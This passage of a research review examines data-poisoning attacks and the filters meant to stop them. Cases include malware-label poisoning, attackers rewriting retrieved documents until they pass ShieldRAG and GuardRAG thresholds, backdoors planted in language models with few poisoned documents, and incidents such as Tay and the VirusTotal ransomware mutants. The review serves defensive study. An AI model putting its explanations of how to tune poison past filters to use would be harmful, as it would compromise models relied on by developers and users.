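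They then tried five filters, each removing the 5% of examples in each class that it rated most suspicious. They also tested Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which uses voting instead of filtering. The table gives the average attack success rate over the eight detectors.

| Defence | Labels from Defender | Labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 92.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% | 86.7% |
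| Sphere and slab | 90.4% | 86.2% |
| Beatrix | 88.8% | 83.1% |
| Loss | 88.5% | 82.1% |
| SCAn | 92.5% | 84.3% |
| DPA, five partitions | 88.9% | 86.4% |

The published averages for the defences differ by up to about two points from averages recalculated from the individual detectors' results, but no defence comes close to stopping the attack by either calculation.

The filters failed because the poisoned files resembled normal programs and many genuine files received more suspicious scores. Poison made up less than 5% of each class, so a filter that ranked it highest could have removed all of it within the 5% limit. A wrong label may not produce a high loss, because 100 similar files with the same wrong label can lower one another's loss, as in the clustered attacks on linear classifiers. The result also depends on the features, since the loss filter reduced the attack's success rate on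 one image-based detector from 100% to 55%.

Yang and colleagues suggest three measures but did not test them: limiting the number or weight of near-identical files, recording where each file came from, and checking files more carefully when antivirus engines disagree or suddenly change their verdict. The limit addresses the attack's need for repetition, but an attacker who knew about it would try to make the copies less alike.

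The attack also assumes that a developer collects the poisoned files. To test how the files would be labelled, Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless programs and 30 altered malware programs to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with more than 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged the harmless programs rose from 0 to 25.9. Many dataset builders call a file malicious when about ten or more engines flag it, so these programs would have received the wrong label. For malware, the average fell only from 52.4 to 29.4, still well above that cut-off. The test is therefore stronger evidence that harmless software can be labelled malicious than that malware can pass as harmless.

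### Filters on retrieved documents

Some of the most direct tests of known thresholds come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering a question. The filters in these tests examine documents retrieved at run time rather than training data, and the poison changes the model's answer without changing its weights. The attacker must still get a harmful document into the region the filter accepts.

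*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores each document by how closely its words match the question and accepts those scoring between −1.5 and 2.0. A low score suggests an irrelevant document, and a very high one may mean that somebody has stuffed the document with words from the question. In one test, the attacker knew both limits, saw each document's score, and used the language model GPT-4o to rewrite the poisoned documents until they passed. The test used 100 questions with five poisoned documents each, and the table shows the effect of allowing more rewriting attempts per question.

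| Rewriting attempts | Poisoned documents past the first filter, per question | Attacker's answer given | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 20% | 56% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 22% | 53% |
| 5 | 1.89 | 25% | 51% |
| 10 | 2.27 | 27% | 51% |

Ten attempts roughly doubled the number of poisoned documents that passed, but the attacker's answer appeared only seven percentage points more often. ShieldRAG's later stages search for further evidence and compare it with the model's stored knowledge, so a document that passes the filter may not determine the answer. A rise of seven questions out of 100 is modest evidence, especially because the rate without rewriting varied from 17% to 20% across three random seeds.

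The result may also understate what a determined attacker could do. Each attempt rewrote one of the five documents, so ten attempts allowed an average of only two per document, and the number passing was still rising when the test stopped. The attacker also did not see the final answers or coordinate the documents across ShieldRAG's later searches. Wei and colleagues leave attacks that do either to future work.

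ShieldRAG's limits are constant, but its scores partly depend on the poison. It weights each word according to how many of the retrieved documents contain it, and adjusts for the documents' average length. The first search retrieves only five documents, so poisoned ones can influence the scores of the others.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate threshold for each question. Poisoned documents that support the same false answer tend to resemble one another, so GuardRAG groups similar documents and removes the most suspicious group of three or more. The threshold determines how close documents must be to form a group. GuardRAG measures the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and puts the threshold in the middle of the largest gap. In one example, the five poisoned documents had distances of 0.32 to 0.36 and the genuine ones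 had distances of at least 0.61, so the threshold of 0.486 separated them.

Jiao and colleagues compared this rule with three fixed thresholds, using five poisoned documents per question. The table gives the shares of poisoned and genuine documents removed, in that order.

| Threshold | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.4 | 54% / 0% | 48% / 0% | 18% / 7% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 67% / 2% | 64% / 0% | 63% / 11% |
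| Fixed at 0.6 | 89% / 12% | 85% / 8% | 83% / 24% |
| Calculated per question | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 95% / 10% |

The per-question threshold removed more poison than any of the fixed ones, and fewer genuine documents than the fixed threshold of 0.6. This is good evidence that a single distance does not suit every question. The attacks in this comparison were not designed to move the per-question threshold, so the results don't show that it is safe from manipulation.

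Two further tests used attacks designed against GuardRAG. In the first, the attacker split the five poisoned documents into groups of three and two with different content. GuardRAG removes only one group per question and ignores groups of two, yet it removed 99% of the poisoned documents. The two groups must therefore almost always have merged because the attacker had not separated them enough. In the second test, the attacker used feedback from the filter to choose five documents from 15 candidates. GuardRAG then removed 72% of the poisoned documents, and the attack succeeded on 23% of questions, compared with 77% without the filter.

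Both attacks spread the poison out, and neither isolates the effect of moving the threshold. In one of Jiao and colleagues' examples, a single irrelevant document lay far from the others and created the largest gap, which put the threshold at 0.697. GuardRAG then grouped four genuine documents with the five poisoned ones and discarded all nine. The outlier was benign and arrived by chance, but an attacker may be able to supply one deliberately, so the effect seems worth testing.

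GuardRAG caps the threshold at about 0.70, a value calculated from clean documents. The cap keeps groups from getting too large, but if the calculated threshold exceeds it, GuardRAG forms no groups and removes nothing for that question. An attacker who could widen the gap enough might therefore turn the filter off. A safer rule might fall back on a moderate fixed threshold, though this would remove more genuine documents.

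### Poison that needs clean data

In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own could plant a backdoor in a language model when the researchers mixed them with clean examples of the same kind. This contradicts defenders' general expectation that clean data weakens poison. That expectation holds for an average, where the shift is proportional to the share of poisoned data.

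They first found this in subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on the teacher's output, even though that output is unrelated to the trait. Adding clean examples while holding the number of poisoned ones constant strengthened the effect. When the total size was held constant, the effect peaked at an intermediate share of poisoned examples and almost disappeared when the data were all clean or all poisoned. The same pattern appeared without a teacher model, and in emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to misbehave more broadly.

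The effect was strongest when the clean examples had the same task and format as the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger and the trait. Unrelated instruction data weakened the trait without eliminating it. In one experiment, removing the trigger from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect of adding clean data. A plausible explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, nothing in the data links the trait to the trigger specifically, whereas clean examples show the model how to respond without the trigger.

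This creates a problem for defenders who judge examples individually or test a suspicious batch by training on it alone, because the batch may look harmless without the clean data it depends on. RONI, the harm-based spam filter, does test messages together with genuine mail, but the messages it uses to measure harm would not contain a new trigger.

Rejecting a fixed percentage of examples could also strengthen a backdoor. Suppose 900 of 1,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned and a filter removes 600 of the poisoned ones. The poison share falls from 90% to 75%, which should reduce the harm if harm depends on an average, but could increase it if the backdoor is stronger at 75% than at 90%. The net effect is uncertain because the filter also reduces the number of poisoned examples. The danger is greatest for small fine-tuning sets from a largely compromised source, since poison usually makes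 up a tiny part of pretraining data.

### When the number matters more than the percentage

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues tested how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining. Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that 250 malicious documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. According to OATML, a research group at the University of Oxford, the largest model trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest, so the attack still worked when the poison share was more than 20 times smaller. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

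The backdoors tested were simple and triggered low-stakes behaviour, so more complicated ones might need more poisoned documents or depend more on the model's size. But the result undermines the idea that a larger training set automatically offers protection. This is probably because a backdoor affects only inputs containing a rare trigger, so extra genuine documents without the trigger give the model little information about how to respond to it.

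The poison made up 0.00016% of the dataset, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*. A filter that rejects 5% of such a dataset discards about 31,000 times as much data as the attacker supplied. It could remove all the poison, but it will fail if the poisoned documents have ordinary scores. Changing the rejection rate to 1% or 10% would matter much less than finding a score that ranks those documents highly.

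Statistics for the whole dataset are little help in detecting the poison. A group of poisoned examples making up 0.00016% of the data would have to lie about 790 standard deviations from the rest to double the variance in one direction. Spectral filtering could still work within a small category that contained most of the poison, but the defender would have to know which category to examine. But so little poison can hardly move a percentile threshold, which means the danger comes almost entirely from documents that pass unnoticed.

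Scoring each document by its content may not reveal poisoning. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) made language models learn a secret that never appeared in their training data. The models learned it indirectly from other text, so a search for the secret itself would find nothing. The attack required poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens (words or parts of words) and did not lower performance on standard tests. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* describes an attack related to subliminal learning that gets past even unrealistically strong dataset filters and works across different families of models.

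### Voting instead of filtering

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, defends against poisoning without an anomaly score or threshold. The defender divides the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every new input. A fixed calculation assigns each example to a group based only on that example's content, so a poisoned example that the attacker adds can affect only one model and change at most one vote.

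This gives a guarantee for each prediction. Suppose 50 models classify an image, and 38 vote "dog", 9 vote "cat" and 3 vote for other labels. "Dog" leads by 29 votes. Each poisoned example can turn one "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which reduces the lead by two. After 14 such changes "dog" still wins by 24 to 23, but a fifteenth would make "cat" the winner. Adding 14 examples therefore cannot change this prediction, however ordinary they look and however much the attacker knows. In general, the number of added examples the guarantee covers is half the winning margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties. Altering an existing example may count as two changes, because its new content can move it to a different group.

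Splitting the data lowers accuracy, since each model learns from only part of it. With 50 groups, each CIFAR-10 model is trained on 1,000 images instead of 50,000. Levine and Feizi's models reached about 70% accuracy in this setting, compared with roughly 90% for a similar network trained on everything. For half of the test images, the guarantee covered at least nine added examples. On MNIST, where a model can learn to recognise digits from far fewer images, it covered more than 500. Using more groups raises the largest possible margin but leaves each model with less data, which can cause more wrong votes and smaller margins.

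Yang and colleagues' malware test split the training data into only five groups. With five groups, even a unanimous vote guarantees protection against only two poisoned files, and the attacker had added about 100 for each target. The attack's success rate of 86% to 89% therefore does not contradict the guarantee. Each model received about 20 of the poisoned files for each target and a fifth of the genuine data, so partitioning did not change the proportion of poisoned files. Some of the published figures, such as 99.67%, cannot come from a single vote on each of 60 targets. They probably average the five models' results. If so, the test does not directly measure the vote's performance.

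The guarantee depends on the number of poisoned examples, which makes it useful against an attack that needs a near-constant number of documents. But protecting a prediction from 250 documents would require a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 language models, each trained on a small fraction of the data. Fewer models might be enough in practice, because the guarantee assumes that one poisoned document can corrupt a model, whereas the smallest number reported to work in Souly and colleagues' headline result was 250. If the data were split into ten groups, each model would see only about 25 of those 250 documents.

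## Reports from deployed systems and surveys of practitioners

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs, simulations and attacks that researchers ran on their own models. Even the ANTIDOTE study, which used traffic from a real network, simulated its attacks. Only a few records describe poisoning in deployed systems, and some show only that somebody submitted poison. Evidence that attackers and defenders were adapting to each other would have to show more, such as poison placed just inside a filter's threshold, or an attacker who changed the poison after the defender changed the filter.

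### Spam reports at Gmail

The clearest first-hand account comes from Google. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's classifier by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

These attackers poisoned the labels rather than the emails. Bursztein gives no threshold, count of false reports or measure of whether the classifier got worse. Four attempts in a few months show persistence, but he does not describe how they differed, so it is unclear whether the later ones were adapted to changes Google had made.

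Bursztein's advice to defenders fits the theory fairly well. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further report less weight, which caps the poison share. Suppose a service receives 1 million genuine reports a week and counts at most ten from each account. A spammer who wants to supply 5% of all reports then needs to send about 53,000, which takes about 5,300 accounts. A well-funded group could afford that many. Bursztein says that limits on accounts and internet addresses have helped create a busy black market in both.

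He also recommends running each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic, and launching it only if it correctly handles a "golden" set of known attacks and normal content. This clean reference set tests the model rather than the data. Comparing each version with the previous one should catch a sudden change, but gradual poisoning could pass every comparison. To catch gradual poisoning, a defender could also compare the new version with a much older one.

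There is better evidence that attackers tune their work against detectors to evade finished models. Bursztein describes underground services where criminals can test malware against antivirus software, and others that disguise malicious files and guarantee that they will go undetected. In a case from MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, researchers noticed that Proofpoint's email protection left its scores in message headers. They sent many emails through the system, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and used the copy to write malicious emails that the real system rated favourably. Both examples make it more plausible that a poisoner could find a threshold, though neither involves poisoning.

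### Ransomware samples on VirusTotal

MITRE also records a poisoning case on VirusTotal, the file-scanning service in the Bi-Iocane study. An attacker used metame, a program that rewrites the code of other programs, to turn one sample of a common ransomware family into many "mutant" variants, and uploaded them. Several antivirus vendors then began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files would not run.

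According to a copy of the original incident summary on Hack Liberty, a code-hosting site, investigators noticed an unusually fast rise in reports of the ransomware family. Many samples had arrived within a short time, with matching text strings, code that was 74% to 98% alike, and the same compile time. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, credits the discovery to McAfee's Advanced Threat Research group. All three records describe the same incident, so they count as one piece of evidence.

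This attacker made little effort to hide, and a simple check for near-identical files would have found the burst. The case therefore shows somebody poisoning a shared data source, but not tuning the poison to a threshold. The effect of the poisoning is also uncertain. MITRE says that the variants poisoned the dataset behind the vendors' models, but the investigators observed only the labels, and none of the records gives a model's accuracy before and after. The labels may not even have been harmful, since a broken copy of ransomware still contains ransomware code.

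The effect of poisoning was clearer with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. According to MITRE, users coordinated to feed it racist and offensive language, partly through a "repeat after me" command, and Tay began using such language with people who had not prompted it. However, MITRE describes no filter that the users had to get past.

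### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) warned about attacks on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software. An attacker could poison a dataset used to fine-tune the agent, or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model that other developers download and build on. Microsoft, the researchers' employer, says that either can trigger remote code execution, meaning that the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine. This statement describes what such attacks can do and is not a record of one.

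A poisoned checkpoint also avoids threshold-based filters, because the model is poisoned before the defender receives it. The same is true of another Microsoft technique, which creates a backdoor by changing the model's weights directly (Kobie, 2026, *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*). Microsoft said it had not seen anyone use this technique in the wild.

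An unverified forum post, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up*, describes something close to a field test. In October 2025, its author uploaded a poisoned set of programming examples to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The dataset had 2,400 downloads by the end of March 2026. The backdoored examples mentioned a GitHub username, so a model's later use of the name would show that it had learned from them. The author does not know whether any model did, or whether anybody noticed the poison. Hugging Face removed the dataset within 48 hours of receiving a report in April.

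If the account is true, poisoned data can stay on a major site for six months. The account provides little evidence about filters, because nobody knows how many of those downloads were used for training or whether any users screened the data first.

### The exchange over artists' images

The best public record of repeated adaptation comes from tools that artists use against image generators. The artist is the attacker, and the model's developer is the defender who wants to detect or remove the poison. Glaze makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it cannot copy the artist's style. Nightshade, from the same team, is designed to corrupt what the model learns, for example by making it associate a word with the wrong kind of image. People have downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times, according to the project page for LightShed, a later attack on both.

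Early on, researchers tried to remove Glaze's changes from protected images. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) answered one such method, whose inventors had shared their code before publication. In 2024 Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr told Glaze's developers about another, noisy upscaling, which adds a lot of random noise to the picture and then uses an image model to fill in what the noise destroyed.

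The Glaze team tested this attack and found that it significantly weakened version 1.1 and had some effect on version 2.0. The attack also removed some of the artist's own detail, which spoiled faces and heavily textured work but mattered less for flat, smooth styles such as cartoons. The team released version 2.1 with changes to resist the attack. After receiving the attackers' code, the team acknowledged that it produced better images than the first tests had suggested, but still judged version 2.1 stronger than earlier versions. Within months, *GLEAN* (2024) reported promising results from a new removal method trained on images protected by version 2.1.

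The two sides also disagreed about whether imperfect protection is worth having. By the Glaze team's account, the attackers thought it was worse than none. The team replied that "security is an ongoing battle" and compared Glaze to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes beat them. The comparison is imperfect because an updated spam filter protects the user from the next message, while artists can apply an updated Glaze only to the copies they control, not to those that somebody else has already made.

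Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the public tools to make poisoned images, then trained a system to recognise and remove the traces. The system identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and wrongly flagged no clean ones. In most of the theory, the attacker studies the filter before choosing the poison, but here the filter's designers could study the poison first because anyone can download the program that makes it.

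Those detection rates are very high, but a training set can contain billions of images. If a developer collected 100,000 Nightshade images, about 20 would pass the filter, and *Nightshade* (2023) is designed to work with few samples. The perfect score on clean images also does not rule out false positives. For example, a filter that made no mistakes on 10,000 clean images could still have a true false positive rate of about 0.03%, or 300,000 images in a billion.

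An artist who poisons images may want a filter to reject them. *Nightshade* argues that if developers detect and discard the poisoned images, the tool still works as a "do-not-train" filter. An artist with that aim does not need to keep the images within what the filter accepts, so a strict threshold is no deterrent. LightShed removes this protection by cleaning the images so that developers can keep them.

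LightShed gives each image a detection score, and its users set the threshold. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applies it with the original thresholds to images treated with Glaze, Nightshade or both. A new version of Nightshade that kept its images just under the threshold would be the kind of filter-aware attack the theory describes. However, the last update that the Glaze home page describes as resisting an attack is version 2.1, which came out before LightShed. The developers may have responded to LightShed elsewhere or without an announcement.

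The protective changes that artists add to their pictures have become easier to remove. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can defeat several protections, and the researchers notified the creators of the protection tools. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) examines what happens when an artist's tool designs its changes against one model and someone cleans and edits the picture with another. The poisoned emails in Koh and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness when the defender trained a different model from the one the attacker expected.

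The exchange therefore shows several rounds of attack and revision, but all the published attacks on the tools came from researchers. LightShed's creators share their code only on request and only for research, and describe their work as a chance to "co-evolve defenses". These papers do not show whether any company cleans its training images this way.

### Campaigns to poison training data in 2026

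In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Artists and designers have their own versions. *This free font "poisons" AI* (Foley, 2026) reported on ShieldFont, a free typeface meant to pollute unauthorised training.

No public measurement seems to link either effort to a change in a commercial model. The laboratory finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't show that either effort would work, because those documents all paired the same trigger with the same response. Unrelated nonsense posted by a crowd of protesters is more like poison placed in random directions, most of which cancels out. A smaller group that agreed on one false claim or one trigger phrase would be more worrying.

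Attempts to influence chatbots can also work without changing the training data. *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026) reported that Israel had spent part of a large influence budget on online material meant for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to pick up. The industry calls this generative engine optimisation, after the search engine optimisation used to raise web pages' rankings. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat such an article on the day it appears, with no change to its weights. Determining whether the articles influenced a chatbot through search or through training would require asking the same questions with web search turned off and comparing models trained before and after the articles appeared.

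### What practitioners report

Surveys could in principle reveal attacks that companies never publicise. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Data poisoning was the most common answer. Twenty-five of the 28 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. The question measured which attacks organisations worried about rather than which they had experienced, and publicity about cases such as Tay may have influenced the answers.

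In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners about their experience of threats as well as their concern about them. They found no feature of an organisation that predicted whether it had faced a threat, but organisations that had faced one, or expected to, had more defences in place. In a later survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, they concluded that academic work often assumes attackers have more information than they would in practice. That is a fair criticism of papers in which the attacker has the defender's training data, but it matters less for thresholds that an attacker can estimate from similar data.

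A much higher figure comes from IO, a company that sells compliance software. In its 2025 survey of about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States, 26% said their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the past year. This figure is hard to interpret because few organisations are equipped to confirm a poisoning attack, so some respondents may have counted suspicious data or other kinds of attack on AI. None of these surveys can show whether an attacker placed poison just inside a threshold, because the respondents would need to have found that poison first.

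### Attacks that nobody notices

Suppose attackers run 100 poisoning campaigns, half of them crude and half tuned to the defender's threshold. If defenders detect 90% of the crude campaigns and 4% of the tuned ones, they will find 45 crude campaigns and two tuned ones. Tuned attacks would then make up about 4% of known campaigns but half of all campaigns. The VirusTotal case fits this pattern, since investigators found it through a sudden burst of files with identical timestamps.

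Tuned attacks may still be rare despite this bias. Crude poison takes less effort, and an attacker facing a weak filter or none has no reason to do better. The two reported cases are consistent with many tuned attacks or only a handful, so incident counts are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen.

Poisoned data that gets past a filter may also stay hidden after training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes poisoned models as inherently difficult to detect. Even if someone triggered a backdoor, a company might mistake the incident for an ordinary error.

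Companies also have a good reason to keep their thresholds and rejection logs private. Bursztein advises operators to tell attackers as little as possible, delay feedback, and avoid returning confidence values. This secrecy makes a threshold harder to find, but stops outside researchers from checking whether anyone has found it.

### What logs and audits could reveal

A useful log would record every submission's score, source and time, along with the threshold in force and the filter's decision. It would need to include accepted submissions as well as rejected ones, because successful poison is among those the filter accepted.

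Poisoned values tuned to pass the filter should then cluster just inside the threshold. For example, if a filter rejects anything above 3, and 1 million genuine values come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 516 of them should fall between 2.9 and 3, give or take about 23 by chance. If an attacker adds 1,000 poisoned values in that range, the count rises to about 1,516. The same poison moves the overall average by only 0.003, so a defender who watched the average would probably miss it.

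A cluster of records just below the threshold can have an innocent cause, such as a product that happens to generate similar records. The defender can test for this by moving the threshold. If it drops to 2.8 and a new cluster forms just below 2.8, especially from the same accounts, someone is probably adjusting their records to stay under it. A log covering several such changes would give direct evidence of repeated adaptation, which neither the Gmail nor the VirusTotal report provides.

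An attacker who expected this check could spread the poison over a wider range of scores, but most of it would then lie further from the threshold and do less harm. The check also works only on scores the defender records, and poison that looks ordinary on all of them would leave no cluster.

Inspecting accepted data by hand takes more work, and how much depends heavily on where the auditor looks. In the same example, about 0.1% of the accepted values are poison, so an auditor would need a random sample of about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including any. About two-thirds of the values between 2.9 and 3 are poison, so a random sample of three from that range would give about the same chance. The auditor would still have to recognise the poison, and the study of altered images found that people often fail to do so.
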